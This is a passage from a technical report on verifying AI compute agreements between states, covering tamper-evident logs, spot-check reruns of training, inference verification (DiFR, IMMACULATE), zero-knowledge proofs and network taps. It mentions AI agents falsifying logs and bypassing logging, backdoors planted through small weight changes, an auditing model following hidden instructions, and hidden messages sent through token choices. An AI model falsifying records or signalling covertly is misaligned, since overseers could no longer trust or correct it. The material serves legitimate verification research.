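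The agreement also has to specify how often the operator publishes a root. Until the evening's root is published, the operator can rewrite that day's entries without leaving a trace. A fixed schedule makes a missing root easy to notice.

### From time-stamping to web certificates

These techniques come from work on ordinary documents. In *How to time-stamp a digital document* (1991), Haber and Stornetta asked how anyone could prove when a digital file was made if its owner could easily change it. Their procedures make it infeasible to back-date a document, even with the time-stamping service's help, and the service never has to see the document. Their company, Surety, began printing a hash in the classified section of the *New York Times* in 1995. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta added trees so that one printed hash could cover many documents.

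*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, describes a way to protect logs on a computer that an intruder might take over. The computer uses a secret key to calculate a code that protects each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in on Friday finds Friday's key but cannot work back to Thursday's, and so cannot forge Thursday's entries. A trusted computer elsewhere holds the first key and can use it to check all the entries. This would help a company whose AI agents try to falsify its logs, as those in the Hugging Face attack did, because entries made before the agents reached the logging computer would be safe. It would not help much against an operator that has controlled the computer since it was installed.

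Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, dropped the assumption that the log's keeper is honest. Auditors challenge the keeper to prove that particular entries are still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the version they saw before. In their tests, a tree-based log took in more than 1,750 events a second and answered more than 8,000 audits a second, so speed was already not a major obstacle in 2009. However, they assumed that the clients sending events were trustworthy, whereas in a data centre under inspection the operator would usually both supply the events and keep the log.

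Certificate Transparency is the largest use of the idea so far. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate from a certificate authority, usually a company, to confirm that the server belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, and someone used a fake Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. In 2013, Laurie and two colleagues at Google published the specification for Certificate Transparency.

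Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. A log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, and browsers are meant to reject certificates without one. Chrome has done so for new certificates since 2018. A certificate's presence in a log does not show that it is genuine, but anyone can read the logs, so a domain owner can look for certificates it never requested.

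### What monitors have found in the certificate logs

In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Symantec's subsidiary Thawte had issued it during an internal test. The company first reported 23 such test certificates. After others searched the logs and found more, Symantec reported another 164 covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. The case contributed to a longer dispute, and by the end of 2018 Chrome no longer accepted certificates from Symantec's old system.

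In a more recent case, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public internet service run by Cloudflare, between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025 and admitted that its monitoring should have caught them.

Monitors also caught a fault in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log in 2021, when a single bit changed, probably because of a hardware error. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, reported that the entries no longer produced the root DigiCert had signed. DigiCert could not repair the log without contradicting its own signature, and stopped adding certificates to it.

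The DigiCert case is good evidence that outsiders can detect a tiny change in a log with millions of entries. The other two cases depended on the domain owner. Google knew it had not requested a certificate for google.com, but few people outside a data centre know what its training log should contain. Certificate Transparency also discourages missing entries, because browsers that enforce it reject unlogged certificates, whereas an unlogged training job runs as well as a logged one.

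### What an AI developer would log

For the three sample rules, a developer's log would need at least five kinds of entry.

| Event | Contents of the entry | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| A job starts or ends | Time, number of chips, hash of the model it starts from | Adding up chip-hours for the compute cap |
| The developer fixes data and code | Root of a Merkle tree over the training files, hash of the program and its settings | Checking files that the developer produces later |
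| The developer saves a model state | Hash of the weights and the other values needed to resume training | Following one model through several jobs |
| The developer tests a model | Hashes of the model and the test, the result | Comparing a published score with the one logged at the time |
| The developer releases a model | Hash of the released model, date, where it runs | Comparing the model with the approved list |

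The log is more useful if the operator makes some of these entries before the events they describe. *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking outsourced training, publishes the roots of the starting model and the dataset before training begins, but keeps the files themselves off the public ledger. If a developer also has to log each test before running it, the developer cannot quietly drop a bad result, because the log will contain a test without an outcome.

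The entries for saved states help expose an operator that splits one run between two project names. If the second job's starting hash matches the hash of the last state the first job saved, the verifier can add the two jobs together and see that they exceed the cap. The operator could change one weight so that the hashes differ, but the second job would then start from a model that appears nowhere in the log, and the operator would have to explain where it came from. The operator could still claim that the second job started from scratch, and someone would have to test that claim against the saved files.

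Each saved state of the 4 × 10^11-parameter model from the earlier example might take about 14 bytes per parameter, or 5.6 terabytes. Saving one every hour for 14 days produces 336 states totaling nearly 1.9 petabytes, while their hashes take up less than 11 kilobytes. The hashes are useful only if the operator also keeps the saved files, and an agreement would have to treat a lost file as a failed check. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed by committing each stage's saved states to a Merkle tree, picking a few at random for later recomputation and letting the developer delete the rest.

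Hashing a single saved state would take 47 minutes on one processor core working at 2 gigabytes a second. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) cuts the data into chunks, hashes them in parallel on the AI chips, and then hashes the list of results. A thousand cores sharing the work this way would need about three seconds.

The entry for a release is meant to connect the model in use with the model that passed the tests, which Scher and Thiergart describe as the purpose of a "cryptographically secure audit trail". They suggest that a protected area inside the chip could hash the model during training, testing and use, and in 2024 they expected this to be feasible within one to four years. The operator could hash the model with ordinary software today, but they note that this would be easier to fake.

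### Measured overhead

In *AIBoMGen* (2026), Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues built a training service that produces a signed list of everything that went into a model and came out of it, including datasets, settings, software environment and test metrics. On one consumer graphics card, producing the list took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job, which was 3% of the shortest job (13 seconds) and less than 0.2% of the longest (231 seconds).

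The service can vouch for its records because customers can only upload data, a model and settings, not run their own programs. Because of this restriction, and because the prototype handles only simple classification and regression tasks, most AI developers could not use it as it stands. Anyone reading the records also has to trust the service, which holds the only signing key. If a developer rents its chips, a cloud provider could run such a service.

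The software in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records much more. At every training step, it adds an entry to a signed hash chain, with fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the step. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory, including replaying 1% of the steps as a check. With the same overhead, the 14-day run in the earlier example would take nearly 17 days. This is only a rough estimate, because that run trains a model 200 times larger and uses 100,000 chips rather than two.

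Liu and Sharma allow for a trainer who controls the training code, data, memory and storage. But the fast version of their system relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and they assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for the use they intend, in which researchers compete on a public leaderboard. But a verifier should expect a state to assign a team of specialists to try to reverse-engineer the program.

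### What a commitment leaves open

If an entry reached the log and went into a published root, removing it later would break the chain. If an AI agent acts by a route that bypasses the logging software, there is no entry to remove and no gap in the chain. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a log for the actions of AI agents, states that an auditor can verify the log's "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator". This applies only to entries included in a published root, which may not cover everything the agents did.

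*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes a system that logs what happened to each training example. The system recovered the history of all 60,000 images in a test dataset, and every recomputed root matched the published one. However, the paper states that the system does not deal with operators who deliberately bypass or suppress logging before the commitment. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) similarly states that its training ledger establishes that nobody has altered the records but does not prove that the computation was correct.

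Even honest witnesses will therefore sign a root that covers a false figure. But the operator has to choose that figure the evening it makes the log entry, before it knows which saved states the verifier will ask to recompute or what the electricity company will report at the end of the month.

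## Checking a training record by recomputing parts of it

A verifier can check a committed training record by repeating some of the training. The verifier needs the training transcript, which includes the saved model states, the data in the order the chips processed it, the code and the settings. Anyone who loads one saved state and trains it on the recorded data with the recorded code should arrive at the next saved state. If the rerun produces a different state, something in the transcript is false.

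Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the run itself, so the verifier repeats a random sample.

### How a spot check works

In the earlier example, a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters for 14 days and saves its state every hour, which divides the run into 336 segments. A spot check would take five steps.

1. Before training, the developer commits to the code, the training data and a random seed, which is a number from which the software generates the model's initial weights.
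2. During training, it logs the hash of each saved state and the order of the data in each segment.
3. After the developer has published the last root of the log, the verifier draws segments at random.
4. For each of these segments, the developer produces the saved states at the start and end and the data in between. The verifier checks the files against the hashes in the log.
5. A computer that both sides trust reruns the segment from its starting state and compares the result with the recorded end state.

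The verifier should also check that each segment starts with the state that ended the previous one, and that the last state is the model the developer released. Both checks require only the hashes.

The seed helps the verifier check whether a training job started from scratch, which the log alone doesn't establish. The verifier can generate the initial weights from the seed and compare their hash with the first one in the log. An operator that secretly continued training an older model would have to fabricate a training history leading from those initial weights to the older model, and the spot checks would test that history.

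*SciCheck* commits each pass through the data separately. It warns against revealing the draws one pass at a time, because a developer that has seen the last draw knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

Rival states might also distrust the draw, since the inspected party could suspect the verifier of choosing the segments that reveal most about that party's methods. To prevent this, each side could commit to a secret number. Both would then reveal their numbers, and the sum would determine which segments are checked.

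Shorter segments take less computing to rerun but need more storage. One hour of training at the example site takes 100,000 chip-hours, so a verifier with 1,000 similar chips would need more than four days to repeat it. It could repeat one minute of training in 100 minutes. But saving the model every minute for 14 days would take about 113 petabytes of storage, compared with 1.9 petabytes for saving it every hour.

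### From Proof-of-Learning to language models

Jia and colleagues proposed this kind of check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) so that a model's owner could prove it had done the training, for instance in a dispute with someone who had copied the weights. Researchers have since forged transcripts that passed early schemes of this kind.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to agreements between states. He assumes the inspected party wants to break the rules, but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. It cannot show directly that it never trained a forbidden model, so his plan relies on a form of compute accounting.

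In Shavit's proposal, software built into the chips occasionally records the part of the model held in each chip's memory. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and for each recorded fragment the operator must produce a transcript that leads to it. The fragments link the transcript to particular chips, which a transcript alone cannot do. Shavit presents the plan as a set of open problems, one of which is ensuring that no false transcript could lead to the same weights.

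Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for tests that take less computation than rerunning training. They consider rerunning the most reliable test of a suspicious segment, but too computationally demanding for more than a few. To find suspicious segments, the verifier can plot how far the weights moved in each one and look for unusual jumps in the model's error. Models also temporarily do better on examples they have just seen, so if a saved state does no better on the examples it supposedly just processed than on others, the recorded data are probably false. These tests caught all the attacks on Proof-of-Learning known at the time.

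SciCheck's verifier first examines statistics that the trainer reports for every training step, a test that takes little compute. When the researchers fabricated part of a run, none of the statistical detectors they tried distinguished it from honest runs much better than chance. Only rerunning segments exposed the fabrication. The 2023 results are consistent with this because Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud examined the saved states, whereas SciCheck's detectors used numbers that a dishonest trainer could copy from an honest run.

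SciCheck's models had between 100,000 and 500,000 parameters, so the model in the example is at least 800,000 times larger. *Trusting What You Cannot See* comes closer to commercial practice. It tests its system, AFTUNE, on language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but only on fine-tuning runs that used about 2,000 examples and took around two minutes. Nobody has published a spot check of a frontier training run.

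### Why honest reruns differ

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI developers often use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two to three significant digits.

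An AI chip splits a long sum among thousands of circuits working in parallel, and the order in which it combines their results varies with the hardware and software. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other reasons results can differ. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some replace numbers very close to zero with zero. Two makes of chip can also produce different random numbers from the same seed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that higher precision reduces such variation but does not guarantee its removal.

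The differences grow over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same training procedure end with different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) conclude in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a verifier cannot check a trained model by repeating the run and comparing hashes, because the hashes would differ even if the developer were honest. Over a short segment, however, the differences are usually small, so the verifier can recompute the segment and accept the developer's record if the two results are close enough.

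SciCheck treats each model state as a point with one coordinate per parameter and calculates

error = distance between rerun end and recorded end ÷ distance between start and rerun end.

If training moves the model by 100 units and the rerun ends 2 units away from the recorded state, the error is 2%. To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a model of its own, reruns segments of that training and multiplies the largest error by ten. If the largest error is 0.5%, the verifier accepts errors of up to 5%.

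This worked badly for SciCheck's image classifiers, because some chip operations did not give exactly the same result when repeated. The tolerance for these models ranged from 5% to 84%. In one test, the trainer computed only 35 steps of a 50-step segment. The segment had an error of 58% and passed, because the tolerance was 65%. If an operator could skip 30% of the work in every segment of the 14-day run, it could use about 10 million of the declared 33 million chip-hours for something else.

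The AFTUNE results are more encouraging. Even with bfloat16, the smallest weight changes that planted a hidden behaviour in a model were orders of magnitude larger than the differences between honest reruns. That gap disappeared in the intermediate values a model computes when in use, where harmful changes could be as small as bfloat16 rounding errors. With 32-bit numbers, the differences between honest reruns shrank by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which restored the gap.

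Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the need for a tolerance. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters using software that fixes the order of every addition, how results are rounded and the source of random numbers. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip or an Apple computer and should get exactly the same bits. The verifier then only has to compare hashes, and a single changed weight makes the check fail.

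Training this way took about five times as long as training with standard optimised software, so the 14-day example would take about 70 days. Hashing the state after every step reduced the speed by another 22%, although the developers expect to avoid most of that by hashing on the AI chips. The software that makes the operations reproducible is proprietary, and a government would want to inspect it before relying on it. The test run used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of the 14-day example.

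A less demanding method is to repeat the training on the same type of chip with the same software, which removes some causes of variation. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek made its training software for DeepSeek-V4 give identical results each time. The paper also cites work on running finished models, where fixing the order of additions made matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, about 20% slower. If training slows by a similar amount, exact reruns at frontier scale may be practical, but the verifier would need a supply of the type of chip the developer used.

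### How many segments to check

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false, and a false segment always fails when the verifier reruns it. A single random draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − f. If the verifier draws k segments independently, all of them miss with probability (1 − f)^k. The probability of finding at least one false segment is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). If only one segment in 10,000 is false, the chance is about 3%.

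A verifier can also use the formula when every check succeeds. It looks for the value of f at which k successful checks in a row would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − f)^k = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives k × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/k. After 300 successful checks, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the segments are false. If 1% or more had been false, the checks would have found at least one false segment at least 95% of the time.

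The rule determines how small a false fraction of the record the verifier must be able to find. Suppose the operator hides a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes 69 million chip-hours at the example site, by logging those hours as other work. A 60-day record covers 144 million chip-hours, so 48% of it would be false. In a one-year record, the false fraction would be 8%.

| What is false | Share of segments | Found with 10 checks | With 30 checks | With 300 checks |
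|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forbidden run hidden in 60 days of records | 48% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| A forbidden run hidden in a year of records | 8% | 57% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| One segment in 100 | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| One segment in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |

Spot checks therefore suit a compute cap well, because an operator can't hide a large run in a small part of the record. Thirty checks of one minute each would take 50,000 chip-hours and cost about $100,000 at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour. This assumes the verifier can rerun all the logged work, including serving customers.

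Spot checks are much weaker when a small violation matters. If an agreement bans certain training data, for example, a developer could process that data in a single segment that the checks might miss. Donaghy and colleagues object to sampling for this reason, since a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They propose that many independent auditors repeat different steps until together they have covered the whole run. That works for a public model, but a state is unlikely to give its transcript to volunteers.

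SciCheck's measurements roughly match the formula. The verifier checked ten segments per run. When a tenth of the run was fabricated, between 31% and 49% of runs passed, depending on the type of model; the formula's upper limit is 35%. The 49% came from the image classifiers, where 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of these, all ten draws missed the fabricated part. With three tenths fabricated, 2% to 4% of runs passed, and with half fabricated, none did. However, the researchers tested only one method of fabrication and did not test transcripts designed to pass a rerun.

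A loose tolerance lowers the chance of detection because some false segments pass. If each false segment fails the check only half the time, the verifier must replace f in the formula with f/2. When 1% of segments are false and the verifier makes 300 checks, the chance of finding at least one false segment then falls from 95% to 78%.

A strict tolerance causes false alarms. SciCheck's spot checks wrongly rejected 3% of the honest image-classifier runs when checking ten segments per run. If errors occurred independently at the same rate per segment, checking 300 segments per run would wrongly reject 60% of honest runs. States checking each other's records should therefore rerun a failed segment again, on different hardware, before making an accusation.

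### Who reruns the segments

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud assume that the verifier receives the full transcript. Few developers would agree to hand it over, because each saved state contains all the weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. If the developer reruns the segments itself, it can keep the transcript private, but the verifier has to trust the developer's computer.

AFTUNE uses a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The enclave can sign a statement identifying the program it is running. A cloud provider's customer selects part of a training run, the enclave reruns it on the provider's premises, and the customer learns only whether that part passed.

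The enclaves in the tests had 16 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a large model with its training data. AFTUNE therefore divides the run into blocks by layers as well as by time. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and if the developer records the values passed between groups of layers, an enclave can check each group separately. In one test, each block covered four of the 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model for eight training steps, making 128 blocks in total.

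Recording the values made training 21% slower and took 146 gigabytes of storage for 76 seconds of training. If the provider had skipped a quarter of the training, checking 5% of the blocks would have exposed it 87% of the time. But even a verifier that checks half of all blocks has only a 50% chance of finding a change to a single block.

Each block took 48 seconds to check, so checking seven, about 5% of the total, would take longer than the training did. Enclaves can check blocks in parallel on ordinary processors, which leaves the AI chips free for other work. But larger models would need larger enclaves. If the model in the example had 100 layers of equal size, the saved state of a single layer would take up 56 gigabytes.

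The customer also has to trust the company that made the processor. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on AI verification by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that enclaves usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This weakness matters more when the building's owner is a state hiding a forbidden run.

For agreements between states, Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it. The facility would not have to be large, since 1,000 chips could rerun thirty one-minute segments from the example site in about 50 hours. But they call it "a tall order". The difficulty is that the verifier must be sure the operator has not tampered with the computers, and the operator must be sure the verifier cannot take the operator's model weights out of the building.

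### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would make the trusted computer unnecessary. It lets a developer convince a verifier that a computation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing anything else about the data. The developer translates the computation into a large system of equations and commits to the values that solve them. The developer then answers random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if any equation did not hold. The verifier can check the answers in less than a second, but producing them takes the developer far longer than the original computation.

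*Trusting What You Cannot See* estimates that recent systems for proving the output of a finished model take thousands of times as much computation as running the model. If proving the 14-day run took a thousand times as much computation as the run itself, it would occupy the example site for 38 years. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than use because it takes much longer, often involves random choices, and consists of steps that each depend on the one before.

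In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider that proving a language model's complete training run takes too much computation to be practical. The first practical systems for proving training, from 2023, were mostly limited to simple statistical models. Kaizen (2024) takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image classifier. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

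Proofs take less computation when the developer changes only a small part of the model. In a method called LoRA, the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds of proving time per step for LoRA, or about 47 hours for 10,000 steps. The final proof is 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in 0.2 seconds. But training a model from scratch changes all its weights, so the developer cannot use this method for the large runs that a compute cap is meant to limit.

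Liang and colleagues prove something more limited, the score of a finished model on a set of test texts. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts, then proves the score without revealing the model's weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights, because the method works with whole numbers. It could support a rule that operators may run only models that have passed certain tests, as long as the verifier also knows that the operator is running the same model. The proof does not show how much compute the developer used to train the model. Research groups at the AViD workshop discussed how to prove training compute as well, but the workshop summary lists evidence about it among the directions for future research.

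## Logs written by equipment the operator does not control

Because the operator writes the log, spot checks cannot reveal work the operator left out of it. Tax offices face the same problem with shopkeepers, so some countries require sealed tills that record every sale in a form the shopkeeper cannot edit. A network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable without altering it, could do the same job in a data centre. If the verifier supplies the tap, the operator cannot keep anything that crosses the cable out of the log.

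Taps are ordinary equipment. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp trading traffic. Those devices were for the network owner's own use, but a treaty would need taps that a rival could use without learning the owner's secrets. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes how this might be done in a 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The design is also called the "Glass Perimeter" because the two sides' machines exchange only light, through glass fibre.

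### From a question to a hash

When a customer sends a question to a chatbot at the example site, a group of a few hundred chips runs the model. The design assumes that this group can communicate with the outside only through a tapped cable.

1. The question arrives through the cable and the answer leaves the same way. An optical splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the light to the verifier's device.
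2. The device cuts the traffic into blocks and hashes each one. It cannot distinguish a chatbot's answer from a file transfer. Its functions are fixed in the circuitry, which leaves a hacker little to attack.
3. The device signs the hashes and sends them towards the verifier. On the way, a splitter gives the operator a copy.
4. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the device has sent out nothing else.
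5. The operator keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and writes a manifest. This is a list of what the hashes cover, such as "these 500 hashes are the answer to request 12".

A dishonest device could still hide secrets in the timing or brightness of its signal, so the operator places a relay on the line. The relay converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and can send the hashes on at random intervals. The verifier might suspect the relay of dropping hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the relayed signal to the verifier's device. The last digits of a time stamp could carry a message, so the device adds none, and both sides record when each hash arrives.

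The manifest is another declaration by the operator, so it may be false. But the hashes also cover any traffic the manifest omits, and the verifier can ask about those hashes too.

The operator could have to store, or be able to reproduce, about 1.7 petabytes of traffic a day. If the site used all its chips to serve the model with 4 × 10^11 parameters, it could produce about 50 million tokens a second, or 4.3 × 10^12 a day. At four bytes per token, that is 17 terabytes of text a day. The cable also carries software, files and control messages, and Cankaya's cost estimate for taps assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the customer traffic. The 1.7 petabytes is the total at that limit. Cankaya lists the real composition of this traffic as an open question.

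### The sealed room

Some weeks later, the verifier picks a random sample of the hashes and sends the list over a one-way link to a sealed room in the data centre. The room contains at least three small clusters of computers, including one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party supplies. Their only connections to outside networks are the monitored links for the audit.

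The operator supplies the traffic that produced the chosen hashes, the model and its settings. Each cluster hashes the traffic again, reassembles the messages and compares them with the manifest. It then reruns the model on the customer's question to see whether the answer matches the log. Finally, it checks the job against the agreement, for example by looking up the model on the approved list. If the agreement bans certain uses, another AI model could check the answers for them, though it might misjudge some or follow instructions hidden in the text.

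The clusters compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if the verdicts match. If the clusters find no problem, the verifier might receive only the hashes it asked about.

Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to vouch for. Cankaya proposes using a small, simple computer to control them. This computer gives the chips the question but withholds the logged answer, so a sabotaged chip cannot copy it. The computer then compares the chips' answer with the logged one.

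An audit can fail in three ways. If the operator cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job or the equipment may be faulty. If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the two sides have to investigate. A machine could also be rigged to fail deliberately, because each failure leaks one bit of information to someone outside. The agreement would therefore have to limit the number of acceptable failures.

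### What each side has to trust

| Part of the system | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters and one-way links | Both | Either side can inspect them, because they contain no computing parts |
| Hashing device | Verifier | The operator recomputes every hash |
| Relay | Operator | The verifier's device compares what it sent with what the relay passed on |
| Clusters in the sealed room | Each side relies on its own | The clusters compare their verdicts |
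| Guards, cameras and sensors | Both | Both sides test the sensors, and inspectors from different backgrounds watch one another |

Each side needs to trust only electronics from its own suppliers. The alternative is a chip that both sides trust, but Cankaya recommends that researchers give this goal a much lower priority. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuits, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple chips.

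Comparing the results of several chips protects against sabotage only if the chips do not share a weakness. The clusters therefore need different suppliers and should share as little code as possible. The operator must also be confident that the verifier's cluster, which handles the operator's model weights, cannot send a signal out of the room. The verifier must be confident that the operator's chips can communicate only through the tapped cable.

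*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a similar tap in more detail. Its "Secure Gateway Device" also removes messages hidden in the headers of network packets, which carry addresses and other delivery information. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the device needs, as in the draw for spot checks. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small sum for parts.

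### Rerunning an answer that varies

Even an honest rerun may give a different answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although its software always picked the most likely token. As in training, the order of additions affects rounding. When a model serves customers, that order also depends on how many other questions the chips are processing at the same time.

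DiFR allows for these differences. A language model gives each possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator discloses the seed that generated the random numbers, the verifier can add the same numbers, and only rounding should cause differences. The verifier feeds the question and the logged answer into the model together, which is often three to five times faster than generating the answer again. For each token, it calculates

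gap = highest total − total of the logged token.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "blue", 7.30 for "grey" and 4.10 for "green". If the log contains "blue", the gap from the highest total is zero. If it contains "grey", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it contains "green", the gap is 3.21, which suggests that the operator used a different model or different settings. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with honest runs.

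Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using two types of Nvidia chip. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. In one test, they simulated an operator that saved money by storing the model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. About 300 tokens of output (roughly 200 words) were enough to distinguish these runs from honest ones almost perfectly. Smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

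The method worked less well when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips and configurations. For the largest model, the verifier could no longer use the average gap to detect a slight increase in the randomness of the answers. This worked again when the verifier used the same type of chip and the same software as the operator.

For this check, the operator only has to keep the text and the seed. A second version of DiFR also records compressed intermediate values from inside the model, and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit weights. These values show that the claimed model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it, so the paper recommends using both versions when the stakes are high.

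The verifier needs the model's weights for either version, which is one reason for a sealed room. The researchers have not tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its answers. They also have not tested a lightly retrained copy of the model, which an operator might use to evade a list of approved models.

An operator could also exploit the tolerance to send a hidden message, by choosing between tokens that are almost equally likely. Cankaya would therefore prefer reruns that match exactly. For that, the operator would have to log the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many questions it processed together. Other hardware could then imitate the original rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a 4-billion-parameter model, but has not yet made it efficient.

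### Committing to intermediate values

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a commercial version of the problem, in which customers pay for one model and suspect the company is running a cheaper one. Its method lets an outsider check this without receiving the model.

The company first publishes a hash of its model. Whenever the model answers a question, the company stores the scores behind each token choice and sends the customer a hash of them. The researchers estimate that the stored scores take up about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models. An auditor poses as a customer and reveals itself only after receiving the answer and the hash. The company must then rerun the question at higher precision in a secure enclave, following the same token choices. The enclave reports how far the stored scores are from the recomputed ones.

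The tests used four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and 1,500 questions on mathematics and general knowledge. When the company substituted a smaller model, the method flagged between 42% and 99% of individual answers. When the company ran the right model with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the method flagged only 1.3% to 10.3%. Even a low detection rate can be enough, because the auditor can ask many questions. If a company cheats on a tenth of its answers and the auditor can detect 1% of those, auditing 3,000 answers gives a 95% chance of exposing the company.

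The method flagged none of the honest answers. The researchers estimate a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000, but they extrapolated this from a few thousand requests. Storing the scores slowed the service by 0.3% to 1%. Each rerun took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, which matters little if the auditor checks only a few thousand answers a day.

At the example site, 1 KB per token would come to as much as 4.3 petabytes a day. Guo and colleagues let the company delete the scores after a set period if nobody asks for an audit. A verifier that wanted to return months later would need the company to keep the scores until then.

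The method assumes that the company cheats to make money and will not use extra computing power to avoid detection, but a state hiding a military project might. The company also writes the commitments itself, and an auditor posing as a customer can test only a service open to the public. An operator could serve the public with the approved model while its own staff used another, and the commitments would not reveal this. A tap on the cable would at least record the staff's traffic.

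Developers have their own reasons to want such tools, which could show whether an employee or an intruder had tampered with a deployed model. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs to link them to a specific set of weights.

A zero-knowledge proof could replace both the enclave and the sealed room. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed a text of 2,048 tokens correctly. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000, could prove about 11,000 answers a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of answers broke the rules.

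Karvonen and colleagues cite a much higher estimate of 18 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer. That estimate is based on a separate proof for each token, whereas Cankaya assumes one proof for the whole answer. Cankaya's assumption seems reasonable, because the tokens are already known by the time of the audit and the model can process them all at once. But zkLLM, like the proofs of test scores, would not exactly reproduce a commercial model's rounding.

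### The pilots

Two companies have begun testing parts of such a system. One of them, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Amodo is also working on hashing network packets, analysing power consumption and wiping memory in a way that outsiders can check.

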